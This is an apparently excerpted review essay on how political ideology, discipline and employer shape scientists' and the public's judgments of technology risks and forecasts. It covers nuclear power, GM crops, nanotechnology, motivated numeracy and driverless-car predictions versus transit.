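Drummond and Fischhoff found that the political divide over stem cells, evolution and climate change was wider among Americans who scored well on a test of scientific knowledge. But a short test doesn't measure what people learn by working in a field. Someone who works on reactors every day has direct experience of them and colleagues who will point out mistakes. If scientists rely on that experience instead of their politics, liberals and conservatives among them should judge a technology's safety in much the same way, and most of the political disagreement should come from journalists and officials, who rely on what other people tell them. Researchers have looked for this pattern since about 1980, mainly in the United States and on nuclear power. They have found some political disagreement among scientists too, along with large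 differences between disciplines and between employers.

### Nuclear power as a stand-in for other quarrels

Rothman and Lichter (1987) proposed in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups had become more worried about new technologies partly as a proxy for criticizing American society. They also argued that journalists' ideologies influenced their coverage of nuclear power, and that this coverage gave the public a mistaken idea of what scientists thought. They used scientists' views as the standard for judging the coverage. Their evidence came from surveys of scientists, journalists and several leadership groups, studies of news coverage, and data on what the public believed scientists thought.

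*Nuclear Power* (1983) reports one of the project's surveys. In October 1980, Cohen and Lichter mailed a 14-page questionnaire to the 472 people they considered most important in American nuclear policy, and 274 replied. The list covered industry executives, financiers, officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (the federal agency that licenses reactors), other regulators, members of Congress and their staff, outside experts, and the heads of environmental and anti-nuclear groups. Cohen and Lichter compared the answers with those of 279 energy scientists whom the project had surveyed separately.

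Among the outside experts, 95% supported nuclear power and 69% wanted to develop it rapidly. The figures for the energy scientists were 95% and 70%. Every activist leader wanted to halt development immediately, and 67% also wanted to dismantle the existing plants. Among the activists, 83% considered accidental release of radioactivity a very serious problem, compared with at most 15% of any other group. All the activists found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable, as did about one in five energy scientists and 2% of industry executives.

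These differences are very large, but only 12 activists replied, and some of them led organizations that existed to oppose nuclear power, so their opposition was almost guaranteed. Cohen and Lichter also compared people by job and did not report each person's position on the left-right scale, so the figures alone cannot show that ideology caused the disagreement.

Cohen and Lichter found that most activists rated 11 of 13 possible problems, from reactor design to sabotage, as very serious. They suggested that these ratings might be a result of the activists' opposition to nuclear power, not a reason for it. That suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to industry executives, only 1% of whom rated accidental releases as very serious and only 2% reactor design. The executives' confidence on so many separate questions could also have come from a general attitude or from their jobs.

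The dispute was partly about values. Among the activists, 83% considered moral issues very important to nuclear development and 50% said the same of engineering issues. Among the industry executives, the figures were 20% and 87%. Cohen and Lichter concluded that the activists need not be irrational, since they ranked moral and social questions above technical ones, and that cost-benefit studies would therefore not persuade them.

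In *Is Opposition to Nuclear Energy an Ideological Critique?* (Helm, Rothman and Lichter 1988), the political scientist Charles Helm disputed Rothman and Lichter's theory that journalists and public interest groups misrepresented the dangers of nuclear power as a substitute for criticizing liberal capitalism. Rothman and Lichter defended the theory in reply.

Even if left-wing leaders do worry more about reactors, it is difficult to prove that they are using reactors as a symbol. They may instead distrust large companies in general and so expect a company to cut corners on safety, which is an ordinary forecast based on prior beliefs. Both kinds of critic would tell a pollster that reactors are unsafe. Asking whether they would accept the same reactor under public ownership might distinguish them, since the second kind should worry less about a reactor that isn't run for profit.

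Rothman and Lichter also took a side in the dispute. In *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, a newspaper article published soon after the Chernobyl accident, they complained that the evening news was again featuring longtime critics of nuclear power and urged the media to listen to the experts. Their position makes a test by other researchers more valuable, though it does not make their findings wrong.

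### Scientists' own politics

For *Ideology and Elites' Perceptions of the Safety of New Technologies*, Plutzer, Maney and O'Connor (1998) telephoned random samples of scientists, journalists and federal policymakers and asked about their political ideology and their attitudes to new technologies. Random sampling improved on using lists of prominent people, who may be prominent partly because they hold strong views.

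Rothman and Lichter's theory implied that journalists would be the most sceptical of safety claims, because they are especially liberal, and that scientists would be free of ideological bias. Plutzer and colleagues estimated how much safety judgments varied with ideology and profession, holding other characteristics constant. Ideology influenced the judgments of scientists as well as those of journalists and officials. People with similar politics still differed slightly by profession.

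This supports the theory's claim that judgments about safety follow political outlook. But if scientists' judgments also follow their politics, their majority opinion is not a neutral standard for measuring journalists' errors, which undermines another part of the theory. A liberal journalist who disagrees with most scientists may be wrong about the evidence, or may disagree partly because the scientists' politics are different.

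Despite this finding, the majority of scientists could have been right about nuclear safety. If liberal scientists overrate a danger and conservative scientists underrate it by the same amount, the average could be close to the truth. Plutzer and colleagues use the word "bias", but different priors could produce the same result without motivated reasoning. The results are also nearly thirty years old. Democratic voters have become more favourable to nuclear power since then, and liberal scientists may have too.

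A survey about nuclear waste seems to contradict Plutzer and colleagues. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991), in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, questioned 1,011 scientists and engineers, 98 state legislators, 947 members of the Sierra Club (an environmental organization), 821 members of business associations and 1,098 members of the public, all in Colorado and New Mexico. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for the work. Respondents rated the risk at each stage of handling nuclear waste from 1 (extreme risk) to 5 (no risk).

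After many controls, ideology predicted only legislators' ratings. A legislator one standard deviation more conservative than another rated the risk about a third of a standard deviation lower. Among scientists, there was no detectable relationship.

Ideology had no detectable effect among either the scientists or the general public. Since the public knew much less about radiation, expertise may not explain the scientists' result. The legislators probably stood out because party politics was their job, though the analysis included only 86 of them.

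The controls are a further problem because they are nearly the same as the opinion the study was trying to explain. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues held constant whether people thought existing technology could make nuclear waste acceptably safe, and whether they thought the only solution was to stop producing it. If a liberal scientist's politics lead to doubts about waste storage, those doubts will also appear in the answers to the control questions, and the analysis will attribute the effect to the doubts instead of the politics. So the result is compatible with that of Plutzer and colleagues. It shows that ideology adds little once we know a scientist's detailed opinions about waste, but ideology may have helped to form those opinions.

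Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also gave a short test on radiation. In every group except the legislators, people who scored higher saw slightly less risk, about a tenth of a standard deviation less for each standard deviation in score. For the four stages of the process, from producing nuclear energy to permanent storage, the gap between scientists and the public was two to four and a half times the gap between the parties. On transporting waste, the scientists' average rating was 3.00 and the public's was 2.06. Within the public, Republicans averaged 2.21 and Democrats 2.00.

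### Judging a danger and choosing a safety rule

Scientists may agree more about a danger than about what to do about it. In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) asked scientists which of three models of cancer risk from very low doses of radiation was most likely to be correct and, separately, which one regulators should assume when setting safety standards. One model assumes little harm below some threshold dose, the linear no-threshold model assumes harm proportional to the dose all the way down, and the supralinear model assumes that low doses do disproportionately more harm.

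The respondents were 872 staff of four US national laboratories and 865 members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticizes nuclear programmes. All had a master's degree or doctorate. On a scale from 1 (strongly liberal) to 7 (strongly conservative), the laboratory staff averaged 4.4 and the network members 2.5.

| Model | Most likely correct: laboratories | Most likely correct: Union | Use for standards: laboratories | Use for standards: Union |
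|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70% | 48% | 28% | 16% |
| Linear no-threshold | 12% | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Supralinear | 3% | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 12% | 12% |

The threshold model, which implies the least danger, was the most popular answer to the factual question in both groups, although the shares choosing it differed by 22 percentage points. About half of each group recommended a stricter model for safety standards than the one they believed, and fewer than 1% recommended a more lenient one. The scientists' answers about regulation alone would therefore have suggested that they expected considerably more cancer than they did.

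Barke and colleagues examined why some people moved to a stricter model and others did not. Ideology made no detectable difference, but an egalitarian outlook did. Among people who thought the threshold model correct, each additional point on a seven-point index of egalitarian views raised the odds of choosing the supralinear model for standards by 35%. The index was itself partly political, since one question was whether corporations and the rich should pay more of the taxes. It probably measures some of the same thing as the ideology scale, and may have absorbed ideology's effect. All the factors together accounted for about 17% of the variation.

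The analysis covers only how people moved from a factual belief to a safety rule, so it does not show whether politics affected the factual belief. Comparing the two groups directly cannot settle that, because they differed in too many other ways. Engineers made up 47% of the laboratory staff and 11% of the Union members, and people join the Union partly because they already agree with it.

We should expect politics to influence views on low-dose radiation more than usual, because the data are so poor. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and ideologies affect scientists particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Kay and colleagues' model of economic forecasters implies the same, since forecasters with noisier data rely more on their priors. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed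 the evidence and concluded that it had strengthened the case for the linear model. Only 12% of the laboratory staff and 21% of the Union members had picked that model as the most likely. Many respondents were not radiation specialists, so the majority view among people with science degrees is not necessarily a good guide to a specialized question.

### Discipline and employer

Scientists also disagree for reasons that have little obvious connection with party politics. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, found that among the 1,011 scientists and engineers, life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Life scientists were also more strongly opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented to them. This might be because biologists study how radiation damages tissue, while engineers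 study the equipment used to contain it.

Scientists' perception of risk also varied with their employer, separately from their discipline. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Scientists may adopt the outlook of the place where they work, or choose a workplace that suits the outlook they already have.

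Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, found a sharper division over genetic engineering. They interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists, mostly molecular biologists, ecologists and plant breeders. Each scientist sorted 36 statements from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The number of statements allowed at each rating was fixed, with few at the extremes, so the scientists had to decide which statements mattered most. The researchers then grouped scientists who had sorted the statements similarly.

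Of the scientists whom the researchers analysed further, 56 fell into two groups. The 31 in the more cautious group emphasized that the environmental effects of genetically modified crops were unpredictable. The 25 in the favourable group emphasized that the crops were useful and carried no unique risks. All 13 ecologists were in the cautious group, while 22 of the 30 molecular biologists and all 11 employees of companies that make the crops were in the favourable group.

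Since ecologists rarely work for such companies, a simple count cannot separate the effects of training and funding. The molecular biologists allow a better comparison because they had similar training. Those with only public funding split seven to seven between the two groups, while 15 of the 16 with some or all of their funding from the industry were in the favourable group. The difference is large, but the sample is small and not random. Companies may also prefer to hire and fund people who already like the technology, as Kvakkestad and colleagues acknowledge.

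Kvakkestad and colleagues did not ask about party politics, so their results do not show how much ideology mattered. But such large effects of funding and training could easily look like a political divide in a country where industry scientists were also more conservative than ecologists.

One group often cared strongly about a statement that hardly interested the other, but the two rarely took opposite sides on the same statement. The cautious group gave its highest rating, 5, to the statement that ecosystems are so complex that the risks of modern biotechnology are unpredictable, while the favourable group gave it −1. The favourable group gave 4 to the statement that gene technology will contribute to sustainable agriculture, and the cautious group gave it −1. Giving both groups the same facts about ecosystems or harvests might therefore change few minds.

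Hochschild and Sen describe a similar difference of attention over genomics. Criminologists focus on using DNA tests to identify criminals, while scholars of race focus on whether genetics will revive the idea of biological races. Four doctoral students who did not know the purpose of the study coded whether each of 640 much-cited articles was optimistic or pessimistic about the effects of genomics. About half of the articles took no position. In criminology, 45% were optimistic and none were pessimistic. In ethnic and racial studies, none were optimistic, 35% were pessimistic and 46% were mixed. Biology was in between, with 32% optimistic and 8% pessimistic.

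The pessimism of the more left-wing fields reverses the usual finding that liberals support science more than conservatives do. A 2006 survey of professors classed 58% of social scientists as liberal, against 45% of biological and physical scientists. But a field's politics only loosely match its pessimism. In the same survey, 38% of sociologists were radicals or on the far left, yet 17% of the sociology articles were optimistic and 8% were pessimistic. Hochschild and Sen also warn that the pattern between fields does not reveal the politics of any individual author. The most pessimistic article in a left-wing field might be by one of its few conservatives. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about ideology than that of Plutzer and colleagues, who recorded each person's politics.

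### Forecasts of energy use and cost

Most of these surveys measured opinions about how safe or desirable a technology was, whereas surveys of AI researchers usually collect predicted dates and probabilities. Cohen and Lichter's questionnaire is a partial exception because it also included questions about the year 2000. Half of the activist leaders expected no increase in American energy needs by then, while majorities of every other group expected an increase of 50% to 100%. Nuclear fission would make a major contribution by 2000 according to 52% of industry executives and none of the activists. All the activists and 16% of the executives expected conservation to make one.

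Each side thus forecast the future it wanted. But the activists were trying to stop reactor construction and promote conservation, so their forecasts were consistent with their plans if they expected to succeed. Forecasts also did not always match preferences. Officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission strongly supported nuclear power, yet only 28% of them expected fission to make a major contribution by 2000. They may have known better than most how slowly new plants were progressing.

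*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three elicitations involving 67 experts in the United States and Europe. In an expert elicitation, specialists give a range of possible values with probabilities attached, instead of a single guess. Each expert estimated the cost of building several kinds of reactor in 2030, excluding interest on loans during construction. They gave a middle estimate, a low figure with a 10% chance that the cost would be lower, and a high figure with a 10% chance that it would be higher. Most did this for several levels of public research spending.

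Cost estimates differed by employer and country, even after adjustment for reactor type and research budget. Experts in public institutions expected costs 14% higher than academics did, and industry experts expected costs 32% higher. American experts expected costs 22% lower than Europeans did. On average, the distance between an expert's own low and high figures was 58% of the middle estimate, so the gap between industry experts and academics was about half as wide as a typical expert's own range.

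Industry experts were the most pessimistic group about reactor costs, though we would expect them to predict cheap reactors if people simply forecast what suited their employer. They may have known more about what goes wrong on building sites, or they may have wanted to show that reactors needed public support. The analysis tests the influence of occupation and country, but not of ideological commitment, because it has no measure of political outlook. The difference between countries is also hard to interpret, because the Americans and Europeans mostly answered separate, though similar, questionnaires.

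The choice of experts can therefore change a forecast even before their politics are considered. *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) extended the analysis to other energy technologies and concluded that some of these biases depend on the technology. The 32% industry effect on reactor costs therefore needs checking before it is applied to solar panels or batteries.

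Nobody can yet check the cost forecasts for 2030 against events, the way the psychologist Philip Tetlock checked political experts' predictions. When seventeen of the forecasters met to discuss their answers and compare their reasoning, only a few changed their estimates, and only by small amounts. The group may have been stubborn, or they may already have known each other's evidence.

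## Experiments on politics and judgments about technology

The surveys of scientists could not show whether politics caused their views on new technologies. Experimenters can randomly assign what people read, but not their political outlooks. They therefore either give the same text to people with different outlooks or give different texts to people who share an outlook. The second design is usually more reliable, because people with different outlooks also tend to start with different beliefs.

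### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules, was a convenient subject in 2006 because few Americans knew anything about it. Those who did mostly liked it, and some researchers inferred that everyone else would like it too as they learned more. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this idea against Kahan's prediction that people would divide by their values.

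Kahan and colleagues questioned 1,862 American adults online in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about benefits, including stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and cheaper energy, and a paragraph about possible risks, including harm from breathing in tiny particles and invisible devices that could spy on people. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be slightly or much greater. The researchers compared separate groups because people questioned both before and after reading a text may change their answers just to seem open-minded.

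The participants also answered 30 questions about their values. Some measured whether they preferred a society with clear ranks (hierarchical) or a more equal one (egalitarian). Others measured whether they thought people should look after themselves (individualist) or one another (communitarian). In Kahan's theory, hierarchical individualists play down technological risks because they admire industry and dislike limits on it, while egalitarian communitarians take the risks seriously because they associate industry with inequality and selfishness.

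The results matched the theory. Among people who read only the definition, about 60% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Among those who read the two paragraphs, about 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians did. Kahan and Rejeski (2009) report in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* that about 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology beforehand, yet 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. The size of the division is uncertain because the 350 participants were split among four types of values, leaving only about 90 of each type.

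To answer the question, people had to weigh benefits against risks, so their answers mixed a forecast with a value judgment. Two people could expect the same improvement in sunscreen and the same small chance of lung damage but disagree about which mattered more. Most of the benefits in the text were consumer products, which individualists may simply value more.

Another experiment in the series makes this explanation more plausible. Participants read balanced information about nanotechnology that emphasized its use either in consumer goods or in monitoring pollution. When the text emphasized consumer goods, individualists saw greater benefits, and egalitarians and communitarians saw greater risks. When it emphasized monitoring pollution, the pattern reversed. Participants seem to have reacted largely to what the technology was for.

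Kahan's group also attributed the arguments to fictional policy experts with recognizably different values. Participants tended to adopt the view of the expert whose values resembled their own, whichever side that expert took. This fits the theory, but it isn't necessarily biased reasoning, because someone who knows nothing about a subject may sensibly rely on an adviser likely to weigh its risks as they would.

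Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. Drummond and Fischhoff found little sign of this in the General Social Survey. Each step towards the conservative end of the scale changed the odds of agreeing with the scientific evidence on nanotechnology by less than 3%, a difference chance could easily have produced. Religion mattered more, since each step towards fundamentalism lowered those odds by 27%. The survey ended in 2010, only a year after the warning, and left-right ideology is not the same as Kahan's measure of values. Still, the experiment shows how people divide after reading and thinking about two paragraphs on nanotechnology, whereas most people outside it never read anything of the kind, and no party told them which side to take.

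### Unwelcome remedies

People may also judge a danger by what others propose to do about it. Campbell and Kay examined this in four studies in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market remedy, such as new green technology.

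Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise by at least as much as a statement predicted when the proposed remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on the remedy. Campbell and Kay found a similar effect on the left, where supporters of gun control played down violent crime when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

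The experiment randomly assigned Republicans to read about one of two remedies, so the two groups should have started with about the same views on warming. Different priors therefore cannot explain the 33-point difference. But the remedy may have changed how much people trusted the statement. A Republican might take a proposed carbon tax as a sign that whoever wrote the statement had a political agenda, and so trust the temperature figure less. Others may have known what they believed about warming but used their answer to object to the tax.

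The temperature statement was a forecast, but not of a technology. *Solution Aversion* implies that someone who dislikes regulation might think a reactor accident less likely if the proposed remedy were a more powerful regulator, but Campbell and Kay did not test this. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* describes an experiment with a technological remedy, in which 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England judged evidence about climate change. Those who had first learned about geoengineering (large technical projects to counteract warming) as a supplement to cutting emissions were less divided by cultural values in their judgments, presumably because the remedy did not consist entirely of restrictions on industry.

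*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four newer experiments, which found that liberals and conservatives moved further apart on an issue's importance when it was paired with one side's solution. People were put off by the other side's solutions and attracted by their own. One experiment also supported the idea that this effect comes partly from a belief that any gain for one party is a loss for the other. These results do not show that forecasts changed, because someone can care less about a danger while still thinking it just as likely.

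### Numeracy and biased reading of data

In 2017 Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic reported an experiment in which political bias was greater among people who were good with numbers, even though such people should be better at reading data, whatever it shows. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of results and asked what it showed. For some participants, the table described a trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
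|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

More patients got better with the cream than without it, but only because more patients used it. The rash improved for 75% of those who used the cream and 84% of those who did not, so the cream seems to have done harm. Many people miss this because they compare only the largest numbers. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so that the cream or the ban appeared to work.

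On the skin cream, participants with better numerical skills gave more correct answers. On the handgun ban, their skills helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Participants whose politics matched the correct answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics it contradicted, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 points among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues called this pattern motivated numeracy and suggested that numerate people used their ability selectively, to protect their group's beliefs.

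Unlike the nanotechnology question, this one had a correct answer that did not depend on values. But *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not find the greater bias among numerate people again, though it had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting it. The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their analysis plan before they collected the data, which prevented them from choosing the analysis that gave the most striking result. *Bayesian or biased?* supports the same conclusion, so the claim that skill with numbers makes political bias worse is now doubtful.

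Partisan gaps in forecasts may depend on what kind of knowledge people have. In a survey around the 2024 presidential election, Farhart and Struby (2025) found that Republicans predicted an inflation rate nearly 3 percentage points higher than Democrats did. The gap was largest among people who knew the most about politics and seemed wider among numerate people, but it was narrower among those who knew more about economics. These are correlations and may have other causes. One plausible explanation is that people who follow politics learn which forecast suits their party, while people who have studied economics learn what causes inflation.

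### Reactions to forecasts

In *Explaining Dissent with Future Forecasts*, part of their book *Warping Time*, Ginsberg and Bachner report that ideology predicted who would reject a forecast much better than education or interest in politics did. They surveyed 1,814 American adults online in May 2017, in a sample that matched the population by age, race and sex. The survey covered eight subjects, including climate change, the national debt, immigration and terrorism, but none of the forecasts was about a technology.

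For each subject, participants were randomly assigned to read a forecast, a contrasting forecast or no forecast. Each forecast was a single sentence with no source, evidence or probability, such as "Climate change will seriously threaten our nation's well-being over the next several years." Participants who read a forecast said whether they agreed with it and then chose between two policies, such as making climate change a top priority or putting jobs and the economy first. The third group chose between the same policies without reading a forecast.

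Around 30% of participants disagreed with the forecast they read. Ginsberg and Bachner compared how strongly ideology, education and interest in politics affected disagreement, holding income, race, age and sex constant. Ideology had the strongest effect on nearly every topic. They concluded that people reject new ideas because of their convictions rather than what they know.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence because Ginsberg and Bachner did not ask participants what they expected before showing them the forecast. Liberals and conservatives already disagreed about climate change in 2017, so they would have answered differently even if the forecast had affected no one. Only the forecasts were randomly assigned, so the finding about ideology is correlational.

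The wording also made a large difference. Only 5% disagreed that countries whose governments "learn to successfully manage their economies" would be better off, a statement that is almost true by definition. But 76.5% disagreed that Americans had little to fear from foreign terrorists. Roughly three-quarters of each group agreed with the climate forecast they read. The two forecasts were compatible, since climate change could be a serious threat while other concerns were more pressing.

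Ginsberg and Bachner also report that reading a forecast changed people's policy preferences by an average of 11.6 percentage points. But they compared the control group with only the participants who agreed with the forecast they read. People who agree that climate change is a serious threat are more likely to want action on it, whether or not they have just read a forecast, so a fair comparison has to include everyone who read the forecast. The last column of this table makes this comparison for climate change and the debt, using their published percentages for people who agreed and people who disagreed.

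| Forecast | Policy that fits it | Support among those who read no forecast | Support among those who agreed | Support among all who read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change will seriously threaten the country | Make climate a top priority | 45.3% | 62.1% | 48.6% |
| Other concerns will be more pressing than climate change | Put the economy first | 54.7% | 67.6% | 58.6% |
| The debt will be a severe burden on today's children | Cut entitlement programmes | 47.6% | 53.0% | 49.4% |
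| The debt does not threaten the economy | Maintain spending | 52.4% | 67.0% | 55.6% |

On these four forecasts, the average effect falls from about 12 points to about 3. Groups of around 600 people can easily differ by 3 points by chance. The table also casts doubt on Ginsberg and Bachner's suggestion that people who reject a forecast react against it. Among those who disagreed that climate change was a serious threat, 91% wanted to put the economy first, but most of them probably wanted that already. If the forecast had provoked a strong reaction, support for climate policy should have been lower among everyone who read it than in the control group, but it was slightly higher.

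### Paying for correct answers

People lose nothing by giving a wrong answer in a survey, so they can use their answers to show support for their party. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber, 2015) reports an experiment on this. Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions on which the two parties usually differ, such as questions about the economy under past presidents. Paying randomly chosen participants a small amount for each correct answer cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When participants were also paid for admitting that they did not know, the total reduction was about 80%.

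The payment for "don't know" matters because many people don't know the answer. If only correct answers earn money, they may as well guess, and their party's answer is as good a guess as any. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna likewise found that payments reduced partisan differences in answers about economic conditions. These results suggest some party gaps in unpaid polls on nuclear power or driverless cars may come from answers that people don't fully believe. But we don't know how much, because both experiments were about political and economic facts.

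Paying people for accuracy would be difficult with many technology forecasts. A researcher can check a past inflation rate immediately, but would have to wait decades to check a prediction that driverless cars will be widespread by 2049. Cheering also can't explain every biased forecast. The professional economists whom Kay and colleagues studied had good reason to be accurate, yet their growth forecasts showed a partisan bias.

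People may also give a biased forecast because they answer an easier question. Comerford and Soll noted that a majority of Americans said the economy was getting worse when objective indicators showed that it was recovering. They argue that people who find it hard to judge a trend report something simpler, such as how good or bad things are now. If so, asking people whether the economy will be better in a year should produce different forecasts from asking them to rate the economy now and to rate how they expect it to be in a year. Similarly, someone asked whether reactors will become safer might instead report how they feel about reactors today.

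### Telling motives from priors

A numerical example illustrates Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's objection to many of these experiments. Suppose a new study reports that a reactor design is safe. Before reading it, a supporter of nuclear power thought there was an 80% chance that the design was safe, and an opponent thought there was a 20% chance. Neither hopes for a particular answer, and both think the study is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time.

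The supporter would expect a sound study to report that the design was safe 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). An unsound study would report it 50% of the time. After reading the study, the supporter should therefore put the chance that it is sound at:

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 60%

The opponent thinks a sound study has only a 26% chance of reporting that the design is safe, and by the same reasoning should put the chance that this study is sound at 34%. If the study had reported that the design was dangerous, the two sides' estimates of its soundness would have been swapped. Each side rates a study more highly when it agrees with them, as in the death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, even though nobody in this example is biased.

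Random assignment does not solve this problem, because researchers cannot assign people's prior beliefs. They can measure those beliefs and control for them, but measurement error could leave some of the problem unsolved.

People may judge forecasts in a similar way. A working paper from the American Political Science Association presents a model in which voters judge the credibility of a politician's prediction by a shortcut, how far it is from their own expectation. The paper treats this as confirmation bias. In the model, extreme predictions persuade people less than moderate ones only if the bias is strong. People on both sides of politics might therefore disbelieve someone who predicts that a technology will transform society within five years, because few of them expected anything so dramatic.

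The objection applies most strongly to Ginsberg and Bachner's finding about ideology, because they only recorded whether people agreed with a forecast, and people's earlier beliefs are enough to explain the pattern.

It also applies to the motivated numeracy experiment, although participants there were asked only what the table showed. Someone already confident that gun bans reduce crime would have reason to recheck the sums if the table seemed to show the opposite, and would be less likely to check an answer that looked right. Mistakes would then follow political lines even if nobody wished to stay loyal to a group. This would still be a reasoning error, since earlier beliefs have no bearing on what a table shows.

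The nanotechnology experiment is less open to this objection because the subject was new to most participants. But people who distrust industry might expect companies to hide the dangers of any new product, and they could reasonably apply that belief to nanotechnology. The experiment is therefore good evidence that values shape opinions about an unfamiliar technology, but weaker evidence that they do so through motivated reasoning.

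The objection is weakest against the solution aversion result, because Campbell and Kay compared people of the same party who had read the same forecast. Only the proposed remedy differed, and a remedy gives no direct information about how much temperatures will rise. Distrust of the statement's source could still explain the result. Researchers could test for it by telling participants that a computer had picked the remedy at random, so the choice revealed nothing about the source's motives.

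The design of *The Fake News Effect* also avoids the problem. A similar test for technology could ask people for the year by which they think driverless cars are as likely as not to be common. They would then read a message that the cars will become common earlier or later than that year, and say how much they trust it. Paying them for accuracy is harder, but researchers could use forecasts that can be checked within months, such as the number of cities with a driverless taxi service by the end of the year.

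## How politically committed forecasts turned out

Old forecasts can be compared with what happened, so they offer a different kind of evidence from experiments, which record how people react to a forecast when they read it. But the comparison is easy to rig, because the person making it also chooses the forecasts. In 2014, readers argued about driverless taxis in the comments on *no, autonomous cars will not “abolish transit” in dense cities*, a Human Transit post by the transit consultant Jarrett Walker. One reader told another that he would probably not see a driverless car in his lifetime. Someone else who doubted the technology predicted that the taxis would waste many miles driving empty between passengers.

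In 2020 Waymo, an Alphabet company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. In the third quarter of 2026 its cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A writer could make the sceptics of 2014 look right or wrong by choosing which reader to quote.

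A rule for choosing forecasts makes it harder to pick only those that suit an argument. The forecaster should have taken a side, or had a stake in the outcome, before making the forecast. The forecast should name a date, a quantity or an event, and enough time should have passed to judge at least part of it. The cases should come from both sides. A dozen forecasts chosen this way still cannot show how often committed people go wrong, because people remember forecasts for being striking. They can show what a forecaster got wrong and whether the forecaster's politics could have caused the error.

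### Driverless cars and the end of public transport

A light rail line commits a city for decades, so opponents of rail spending had a strong argument if driverless cars were about to make trains obsolete. In *Rail transit advocates and governments are not ready for the robocar revolution*, Braun (2014) predicted that smart cars would "obliterate" the case for spending billions on rail "within a decade or so". Braun expected Nissan to sell highly autonomous cars in 2020 and thought Google might get them to consumers by 2017.

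Randal O'Toole, a transport analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the most specific forecasts. In *Transit is dead. Let's prepare for the next mobility revolution*, O'Toole (2016) compared transit's average cost of $1.03 per passenger mile with a bank's estimate of 29 cents for shared driverless cars. He therefore expected transit to disappear except in places too dense for cars, which in the United States mainly meant New York. In an October 2017 Cato paper, he wrote that transit would probably be extinct by 2030 outside a few very dense areas. The next year he told a reporter that by 2030 most transit agencies would be "zombie agencies" that existed mainly to collect taxes and pay off their debts.

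That reporter was Badger (2018), and *Pave Over the Subway?* also reports O'Toole's acknowledgment that he had thought transit wasteful long before driverless cars came into view. His advice against building rail therefore came before the forecast that supported it. The advice may not have produced the forecast, since years of studying transit budgets could also lead someone to expect the agencies to fail. But the economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist shared his worries without sharing his timetable, agreeing that neglected maintenance and unfunded pensions were real problems for transit while doubting that driverless cars were "right around the corner".

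The forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive were partly right. In 2020 nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision, so the carmakers had not kept the promises that Braun and O'Toole relied on. But O'Toole's 2017 paper also cited predictions that ride-hailing companies would begin using driverless cars within five years, and Waymo's Phoenix service did so in that time.

Growth since then has been fast. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa that September. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas; the total depends on where one city ends and another begins. In October, Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).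 California's data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week.

These numbers are still small compared with public transport. The American Public Transportation Association counted about 7.7 billion transit trips in 2024, or roughly 640 million a month. If the figure of 4 million monthly Waymo trips in Herger's headline is correct, it equals about 0.6% of that monthly total.

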